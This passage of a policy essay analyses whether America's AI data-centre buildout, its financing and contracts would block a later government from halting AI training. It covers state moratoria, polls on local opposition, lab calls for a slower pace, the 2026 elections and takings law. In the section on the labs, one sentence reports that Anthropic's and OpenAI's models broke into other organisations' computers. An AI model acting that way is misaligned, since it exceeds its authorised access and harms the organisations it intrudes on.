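| Virginia | 17,378 | 36,406 | Kept the tax exemption, added an electricity tax |
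| Texas | 7,036 | 98,633 | Paused approvals, then resumed permits |
| New York | 205 | 9,797 | Paused permits for up to a year |

The pattern fits the lock-in argument, but three states are too few to establish it. Maine's moratorium failed even though the state has hardly any large data centres. Oregon has many, yet its governor asked regulators to pause permits in October, according to DCD's *Oregon Governor Tina Kotek asks state environmental regulator to pause permits*. A Virginia senator proposed a three-year moratorium the same month.

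Texas also suggests that politicians can abandon the buildout quickly. Abbott had been one of its leading promoters, but in August he said the companies had "dug their own grave". Pennsylvania's Governor Josh Shapiro celebrated a $20 billion Amazon investment in 2025 and tightened the rules a year later. Neither seems to have felt bound by his earlier support, and neither had to close anything already running.

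### Whether opponents of a building want to halt AI

Most people who oppose a local data centre give reasons that have little to do with AI itself. When Gallup asked opponents in April to give their reasons in their own words, half mentioned the use of resources, including 18% who named water and 18% who named energy (*Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*). About a fifth mentioned traffic, land use or other effects on local life, and a similar share mentioned bills and other costs. Most of the remaining answers were worries about AI.

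The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) separates opposition to local data centres from pessimism about AI. Opposition to local construction rose by 12 points, while the share of people who expected AI to be bad for the country did not change significantly and was 39% in the summer. Among people who used AI often, 29% expected harm, compared with 54% of those who never used it. But the two groups opposed a data centre in their area at almost the same rate, 60% of frequent users and 64% of non-users.

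Many Americans want restraint on AI, but that is separate from opposing data centres. In the Annenberg survey, 68%, including a majority of Republicans, said the government had done too little to regulate AI. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence, surveyed 2,000 adults in the autumn of 2025 and found that 64% wanted superhuman AI delayed until it was proven safe, or never built. People can hold such views without much effort or attention, whereas the neighbours of a building site turn up at meetings.

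Whether premise 4 holds, that opposition from people harmed by the buildout does not cancel the resistance to a halt, therefore depends on which measure is proposed. A construction moratorium gives neighbours what they want. A compute limit leaves an existing campus with the same noise, water use and power lines, so neighbours have little reason to campaign for it. A shutdown would relieve them but also take AI away from its users, and 59% of the people in the Annenberg survey had used it at least a few times in the past month.

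Local opposition could still make a later halt easier by keeping data centres from opening. Each unbuilt one-gigawatt campus lowers the value at risk by up to $41 billion. But if the company builds in another state instead, as the operator Digital Realty told Reuters it expected after New York's order, the national total hardly changes.

Opposition may also lead companies to spend more on winning support. In the American Infrastructure Alliance's own polling, 67% of Ohioans viewed data centres unfavourably and 18% favourably, but the balance reversed when the companies promised low electricity bills, jobs and tax revenue. The alliance has an interest in that result. If companies act on it, though, more towns will receive payments that depend on a data centre staying open, which would give those towns a reason to defend the buildout.

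The construction moratorium that Senator Sanders proposed in March is an attempt to join two causes, since neighbours who care about water and voters who fear superintelligence could both support it. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced an identical House bill in June, and legislators in six states have proposed ten similar bills.

The bill is a weak way to stop AI development because, as ControlAI pointed out, laboratories could go on training in existing data centres. It wins support from people who live near data centres, but it antagonises the building unions, which have less reason to oppose a compute limit.

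Another criticism is that the bill ties AI safety to one political camp. Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez are among the best-known figures on the American left, and Townhall's commentary already dismisses opponents of data centres as people who follow "Chinese propaganda and socialists". If Republicans come to see any limit on AI as part of a left-wing programme, a halt will be harder to pass and easier to repeal. The risk seems greater in Congress than in the states. In the Annenberg survey, 54% of Republicans opposed a local data centre, and a Republican governor ordered the Texas pause.

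### Laboratories that ask for a slower pace

The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have both supported restraint, although on a simple reading of Olson the companies with the most to lose should resist it. Both companies rent enormous amounts of computing and have promised to rent much more. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed that outside evaluators work inside the laboratories, that companies coordinate the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate across borders. Sam Altman of OpenAI said he agreed. Anthropic committed itself to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it, the news agency ANI reported.

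They may simply be worried. Both companies had just seen their own models break into other organisations' computers, and both had paused some training as a result. Anthropic has also funded efforts to promote regulation. It provided $40 million of Public First Action's $80 million, about seven times what it spent on federal lobbying in the first nine months of 2026, and the group used the money to help elect people who want stricter rules for companies like Anthropic. But Anthropic gave up its earlier promise to unilaterally pause the training of dangerous models, which suggests that its concern has limits when rivals keep going.

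A slower pace could also help the companies that are ahead. If every laboratory has to slow down, smaller ones have less chance to overtake the leaders, who can spend longer selling their existing models. The antitrust protection that OpenAI sought would let competitors exchange safety information, but critics could fairly ask whether it would also help them limit competition. Self-interest explains support for a mild slowdown better than support for a halt. In McCluskey's model of a two-year pause, the frontier laboratories lose a larger share of their value than hyperscalers or chip makers do.

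The commitments so far cost little, since evaluators are far cheaper than a gigawatt of computing and neither company has offered to cap its training or cancel a lease. Within about two weeks of Altman's statement, OpenAI appeared as a backer of the alliance against construction moratoria. The two positions are compatible, because Plan A also slows development while construction continues, but a company that wanted only to protect its supply of computing would have done the same.

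OpenAI and Anthropic also contain competing interests. Brockman, who helps run OpenAI, gave $25 million to a network that opposes strict regulation, and OpenAI employees persuaded him not to give another $25 million. Skilled staff are few, well paid and hard to replace, so they too are a small group with influence. Olson's argument implies that they will find it easy to act together once they share a goal, whatever it is.

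The two companies have probably acted as they have so far because it cost them little, though genuine concern probably better explains Anthropic's political donations. Companies that accept outside evaluators might still fight a compute limit that lasted for years. Both companies have signed long contracts for computing capacity because they expect to have better models to sell, and under such a limit they would owe the rent whether or not inference used all of that capacity.

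## What a later government could undo, and at what price

Many of the loans, leases and power contracts behind the buildout will still be in force when the next president takes office in January 2029. Premise 5, that the effect outlasts the government that began it, depends on what would stop that president and Congress from changing course.

A policy can survive a change of government for three reasons. The new government may agree with it. It may dislike the policy but face the same donors, unions, county budgets and Chinese competition as its predecessor. Or the law may forbid it to end the policy, or make it pay for doing so. Only the last two reasons support the lock-in argument, because a government that agrees with a policy is not trapped by it.

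### What the winners of November promised

Democrats took the governorships of Texas, Georgia, Ohio, Iowa and Nevada, which together hold 37% of the country's planned data-centre capacity, according to The National's *Democrats’ midterm gains put US data centre boom under pressure* (2026). Nine states now have a governor or governor-elect who has promised or imposed a pause, and Cleanview's *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America’s Planned Data Centers* reports that those states hold 41% of planned capacity.

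The largest share is in Texas, where governor-elect Gina Hinojosa has described her position in several ways. In July she wanted "a moratorium until a legislative session that puts Texans first" (Gina Hinojosa campaign, *Hinojosa Calls on Greg Abbott to Put Moratorium on Data Centers*, 2026). Two days after the election she told CNN that Texas needed "to stop what we are doing with data centers" until it had laws to protect residents (Pitas and Acharya, *Texas governor-elect says state will have laws to shield citizens*). But she has also said she does not think she can stop projects already approved (Energy News Beat, *Hinojosa Wants a Moratorium on New Data-Center Permits*). A *New York Times* article lists her among the election winners who want to make data centres benefit their communities, "not stop them entirely" (quoted in The National Memo, *Why A Moratorium On New Data Centers Makes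 Sense*).

Hinojosa can probably extend Governor Abbott's pause on her own authority. Ending the industry's tax breaks and giving towns a say over new sites will probably need the legislature, according to Texas Public Radio's *Texas Democrats promised to rein in data centers* (2026), and Republicans still control the state Senate. Most senators have signed on to their own bill, which would set rules on cooling, water, the grid and tax relief from September 2027. If it passed, Hinojosa would have some of the laws she is waiting for and less reason to continue the pause.

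All this falls far short of halting AI. Hinojosa has promised only a temporary moratorium on construction in Texas, and a laboratory could go on training larger models in any data centre already running there. Cleanview notes that such pledges target new construction, so the 56.7 gigawatts already being built nationwide are less exposed. At the example's price of $41 billion per gigawatt, those sites would cost about $2.3 trillion to complete.

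Support for a ban or moratorium on data centres is weaker in Congress. Data Center Watch's *Support for Data Center Regulation Gains Ground in 2026 Midterm Elections* (2026) found that 61 of the 393 House and Senate winners it examined, or 16%, backed one at some level of government, while 62% preferred regulation or conditions. Among Democrats, 23% backed a ban or moratorium, compared with 3% of Republicans. At least 47 winners ran on a federal moratorium, according to Slade, Stockton and colleagues in *The midterms’ biggest loser is a political lesson*, but a bill needs 218 votes in the House. These counts cover positions on data centres, so they do not show how many members would vote to limit AI training.

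The elections weaken the case that later governments will always face the same interests. New Mexico state representative Nathan Small was an early backer of Project Jupiter, a campus for Oracle and OpenAI, but now supports a moratorium because constituents complained about electricity prices and water. KRWG's *New Mexico lawmakers draft data center ground rules for 2027 session* (2026) also quotes a colleague, Micaela Lara Cadena, who suspects that converts like him will weaken the rules. Even if she is right, defending the project openly had become too politically risky for him.

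So far the backlash has threatened planned data centres much more than existing ones, including those under construction, as one would expect if the lock-in argument is right. New Mexico's governor-elect, Deb Haaland, wrote that Project Jupiter would "not exist" if she had been governor, but she has promised only to pause new large projects and apply strict standards to any further permits. Michael Webber, an energy researcher at the University of Texas, told KUT News that "It's really hard and expensive to stop projects that are partway through", and that reversing tax breaks agreed under Abbott might be illegal.

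### The Democrats who wrote the permitting law

Two of the four senators who introduced the permitting law of December 2026 were Democrats, Martin Heinrich of New Mexico and Sheldon Whitehouse of Rhode Island. The Senate passed it 62 to 33 two weeks after the election. Fourteen Democrats and one independent voted for it (WXXI News, *Senate passes bipartisan energy bill amid environmental concerns*, 2026). Those Democrats included Chuck Schumer, the party's Senate leader (Edwards, *What BAAJA bill means for data centers*, 2026). Only two Republicans voted against it, so the other 31 votes against came from the Democratic side.

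Some Democrats therefore still support faster construction after the election. But Heinrich presented the bill as a way to make data centres pay. His office cited an estimate that they would contribute about $55 billion to transmission costs over ten years, $35 billion more than under existing policy. Other supporters hoped the bill would speed up wind and solar power. A senator could support the bill for all these reasons and still vote to limit the training of dangerous models.

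Senate Democrats also insisted on limits to the president's power to revoke permits, because President Trump had revoked permits for wind farms and tried to stop work on others, according to Heatmap's *What a President Can and Can’t Do Under the Senate Permitting Bill* (2026). A party that expects to lose power some day may give up some of its own freedom to restrict its opponents. The limits protect fossil-fuel projects just as much, including gas plants built for data centres.

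Morgan Stanley's base case in August 2026 was that the federal government would not impose a nationwide moratorium on data centres, because a moratorium would weaken the United States against China. The bank expected continued federal help with permits, energy and incentives, and thought local decisions would be the real constraint (Lichtenberg, 2026, *‘Capital alone no longer clears a site’*). The December law fits that forecast. But the bank made the forecast before Democrats won Congress, and it concerned construction. A government could ban large training runs without restricting construction.

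One election also cannot show what would happen after a serious AI disaster. Voters in 2026 were worried about prices, water and noise. A disaster could change their priorities in days, as Fukushima did in Germany, and few politicians might then want to be seen with an industry that had bought influence. But if a rival country's AI had done the damage, Americans might instead demand more data centres for defence.

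### What a president and Congress can cancel

A president can revoke an executive order with a signature, and agencies can change a regulation through a formal proceeding, but only Congress can repeal a statute. Most bills, including one to repeal the permitting law, need 60 votes in the Senate, but Congress can pass tax measures through a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority. The full first-year deduction for computing equipment is therefore easier to repeal than the permitting law, although Congress called both permanent. No Congress can stop a later one from changing its laws, but the government may have to pay if the change breaks a signed contract or triggers a constitutional right to compensation.

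The permitting law limits agencies more than it limits Congress. KUNC's *New federal permitting law will have environmental consequences in Colorado* (2026) quotes Heidi McIntosh of the environmental law group Earthjustice, who describes the law's rule against revoking permits as an attempt to set approvals "in stone". But Beveridge & Diamond note an exemption for actions that other laws authorise, which would presumably cover a halt ordered by statute. According to Legal 500, the September bill also let an agency act against urgent harm to life or national security that new information had revealed. The agency would have to prove the danger by clear and convincing evidence, which might be difficult before any harm had occurred.

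The law can also make it expensive for a government to interfere with energy projects. If regulators treat one kind of energy project worse than another, a court can award the owner 25% to 50% of its qualifying costs. For the $2 billion gas plant in the earlier example, that would be $0.5 billion to $1 billion. A ban on running AI chips would leave the plant's permits in force, so it probably would not trigger an award.

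Congress can avoid some future claims by preventing federal leases. At least a dozen Democrats have proposed or endorsed bills to ban data centres on public land, according to American Journal News' *Dems take first steps to curb data center expansion*. Trump could veto such a bill, and a successor may have to buy out every lease his administration signs before 2029.

Most data centres stand on private land, where a president needs legal authority to restrict them. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman lacked the authority to seize steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. A president might rely on the Defense Production Act, which gives presidents some control over materials and facilities needed for national defence, but it is unsettled whether the Act would support an order to stop training AI. The Court has recently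 required clear authorisation from Congress for regulations with very large economic effects, so a new statute would be a much safer legal basis for such an order.

### When a halt would be a taking

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. If the government seized an owner's chips, it would normally have to pay for them. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court applied this rule to raisins that a federal marketing program required growers to hand over. When a law only restricts how people use their property, the government usually owes nothing, but a severe restriction can amount to a regulatory taking.

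The main test comes from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978). A railway company wanted to build an office tower on top of Grand Central Terminal, and the city refused because the station was a landmark. The Court set out three factors for judges to weigh:

- the economic effect on the owner
- how far the rule interferes with "distinct investment-backed expectations"
- the character of the government's action, such as whether it physically occupies the property or regulates in the public interest

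The company lost because it could still run the station at a reasonable return, as it always had, and could use some of its building rights on nearby sites. Judges have no formula for combining the factors, so the result of a new case is hard to predict.

A ban on large training runs would probably survive this test. The owner of the example campus would lose between nothing and 80% ($22.6 billion) of the $28.2 billion that its assets could still earn after three years. It might argue that the law had destroyed all the value of its right to train, but courts normally consider the property as a whole. They have also accepted very large losses. In *Hadacheck v. Sebastian* (1915), a Los Angeles ban on brickmaking cut the value of a man's land from about $800,000 to $60,000, and he received no compensation.

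The owner's best argument would rest on its expectations, because it bought the chips while the federal government was urging companies to build. The government could answer that AI companies had themselves warned of catastrophe and asked for regulation. That answer would be stronger for chips bought after Congress received a bill to ban large training runs, although a bill that has not passed gives owners only weak notice. The third factor would favour the government if it could show that the ban protected the public from a real danger.

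It is much harder to predict whether a full shutdown would require compensation. Under *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), a regulation that removes all economically beneficial use of land requires compensation, unless the use was already unlawful under older principles such as nuisance. A data centre shutdown might fall outside that rule because the site could still house ordinary computing or a factory. Chip owners may be in a weaker position, because the Court also wrote in *Lucas* that owners of personal property (anything other than land and buildings) should expect that new regulation might make it worthless.

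The closest precedent may be an order of October 1942 that closed most American gold mines. The government hoped that the miners would move to copper and other metals needed for the war, and it lifted the order in 1945. The owners sued, and in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958) the Supreme Court ruled that they were entitled to no compensation, since the government had not taken possession of the mines. A government could similarly order owners to switch off their chips and leave them in place. But the gold was still in the ground when the mines reopened, whereas chips would lose most of their value in three years. The judges also gave weight to the emergency of war, and a later court might not treat a predicted AI disaster the same way.

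A temporary shutdown would not automatically entitle owners to payment. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the Court applied the *Penn Central* factors to a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe. That is a short delay for land but nearly half the life of an AI chip, and the Court has not decided how to treat property that ages so quickly.

Even a strong takings claim would rarely block a halt. When the law provides a way to obtain compensation, courts generally let the government act, and they decide afterwards what it owes. Owners would bring their claims in the Court of Federal Claims, and the Treasury might not have to pay for years.

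### Broken contracts and reliance

A company with a federal contract may have a stronger claim than one that only owns property. In the 1980s, federal regulators persuaded healthy savings banks to take over failing ones by letting them count an intangible asset, called supervisory goodwill, towards the capital they had to hold. Congress severely restricted this in 1989, and regulators soon seized two of the three banks in what became the leading case, *United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996). The Supreme Court ruled that Congress could change the law but that the government owed damages because it had promised to bear the risk of such a change.

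Damages for breach of contract can include the profit the company expected. If the company cannot prove that profit, a court may award what it spent in reliance on the promise or return what it paid. In *Mobil Oil Exploration v. United States* (2000), two oil companies had paid $156 million for leases off North Carolina, and a new law then delayed their plans. The Supreme Court ordered the government to return the money, even though the companies might never have received permission to drill.

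Most data-centre owners could not rely on *Winstar*, because the government never promised them anything by contract. Neither a speech praising AI nor an ordinary permit is such a promise. A tenant on federal land has a contract, but unless the contract protects the tenant against changes in the law, the government could argue that a nationwide halt was a general public act and not a breach. How well that defence would work is unsettled, partly because the justices in the *Winstar* majority gave different reasons for their decision. Federal purchasing contracts are usually safer for the government, because it can cancel them for its own convenience and pay for work done but not for lost future profits.

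Companies could also argue that they had relied on existing policy. In *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020), the Supreme Court stopped the first Trump administration from ending a programme that protected people brought to the country illegally as children. The administration could have ended it lawfully, but had failed to consider how people had planned their lives around it. This failure delayed the administration's plan by almost three years, most of a presidential term.

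An agency that restricted AI training would therefore have to consider what companies had spent and explain why the danger mattered more, but it would not have to pay them for having relied on the old policy. American law has no general right to compensation like the one German reactor owners won for investments they made because of the 2010 extension. Congress does not have to explain its decision this way, which is another reason to base a halt on a statute.

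The table gives the likely results if Congress passed the halt into law.

| Claim | Ban on large training runs | Full shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Taking of chips | Probably fails | Unsettled if the owner keeps them; strong if officials remove them |
| Taking of land and buildings | Probably fails | Unsettled; depends on other uses of the site |
| Breach of a federal contract | Fails unless the contract protects training | Stronger if the contract promises that the site may operate; defence unsettled |
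| Reliance on earlier policy | Weak against Congress | Weak against Congress |

### Three ways to price a buyout

A government may choose to compensate owners even when no court would require it, because compensation weakens their opposition. It could pay nothing, the undepreciated cost of the assets, or the earnings they would have produced. The table compares these options, in billions of dollars, for a permanent shutdown of the example campus after three years.

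| Basis of payment | Campus breaks even | Half the earnings | Twice the earnings |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No compensation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Undepreciated cost | 25.1 | 25.1 | 25.1 |
| Lost earnings | 28.2 | 14.1 | 56.5 |

Undepreciated cost is the easiest basis for compensation to check, because the owner has invoices and a depreciation schedule. But it would overpay the owners of poor investments. The owner of a campus with half the break-even earnings would receive $11.0 billion more than the campus could have earned, and so might welcome a shutdown. The owner of the most profitable campus would receive $31.4 billion less than it could have earned, and so would have a strong reason to oppose one.

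Payment for lost earnings treats owners more evenly but gives them a strong incentive to exaggerate their forecasts. If a court found a taking, it would normally award fair market value, which depends on what a buyer expects the property to earn. The government and the owners would then argue about how valuable AI would have become without a halt.

A national buyout would be very expensive. If the five large technology companies kept spending $801 billion a year, their undepreciated assets would be worth about $2.5 trillion in January 2029, by the earlier formula. That is too high for American AI data centres because it includes foreign sites and assets unrelated to AI, though it leaves out smaller owners. Borrowing $2.5 trillion at 4.5% would cost the Treasury about $115 billion a year in interest. The government could afford that if it thought the danger was extreme, but it would be hard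 to justify to voters who had never wanted the data centres.

Much of the money would go to lenders. If they had financed 90% of the example campus, as they did with Hyperion, they would have lent $36.9 billion. A payment of $25.1 billion would cover the debt only if the owner had already repaid about a third of it, and even then shareholders would get nothing. Shareholders might therefore keep fighting a halt after the lenders had accepted the government's terms. Laboratories and chip makers would have even less reason to settle, because none of these methods pays for the growth they expected from future models.

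Advance notice could replace much of the payment. If the government announced the shutdown three years ahead, the owner could use the original chips for their full six-year life. The owner's loss at the time of the announcement would fall from $28.2 billion to $8.5 billion, nearly all of it on buildings and power works. This would help in a planned halt, but not if the government had to act within days.

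To compensate data centre owners for a compute limit, the government would have to estimate how much rent each would lose. It could instead wait and pay the actual shortfall, but an owner with guaranteed income would have little reason to look for inference customers.

### Whether a promise to pay encourages building

If companies expect compensation, they will build more data centres that a later government might have to close. Suppose investors see a 30% chance of a permanent shutdown after three years. Without compensation, they would build the example campus only if they expected it to earn at least 18% more than it would need to break even with no shutdown risk. If they expected the government to repay undepreciated cost, they would need only 2% more. If they expected payment for all lost earnings, they would need no extra earnings.

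Refusing in advance to pay may not solve the problem, because companies might not believe the refusal. In a well-known 1977 example from the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott, a government says it will not build flood defences on a plain, to keep people from living there. People build houses anyway, because they know the government will build the defences once enough of them live there. A hyperscaler might similarly expect Congress to rescue its lenders.

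A cut-off date would reduce the problem, as FERC's did when it limited utilities' claims for stranded costs. Congress could promise to compensate companies for assets they owned on a certain date, but not for later purchases. If the date were 1 January 2027 and spending stayed level, compensation at undepreciated cost in January 2029 would fall from about $2.5 trillion to $1.1 trillion. The date would have to be earlier than the announcement, or companies would rush to buy chips before the cut-off. The promise would be more believable if the law gave lenders time to adjust, since a later Congress would then have less reason to fear a financial crisis.

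A cut-off date would give companies clear notice, and so weaken their claim under *Penn Central* that a halt had upset reasonable expectations. But it cannot remove a constitutional right to compensation, and in *Palazzolo v. Rhode Island* (2001) the Supreme Court refused to treat notice of a restriction as an automatic bar to compensation.

Agencies could put the same notice into new contracts. A federal loan or lease could state that the government may restrict AI training without paying damages, and a company that disliked the clause could borrow or build elsewhere. Permits are less suitable, because courts require their conditions to be closely related to the harm the permit is meant to control. An agency would probably lose in court if it made a developer give up claims over AI training in return for permission to fill a wetland. The Trump administration has little reason to add such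 clauses to the loans and leases it signs before January 2029, and Congress could require them only with Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.
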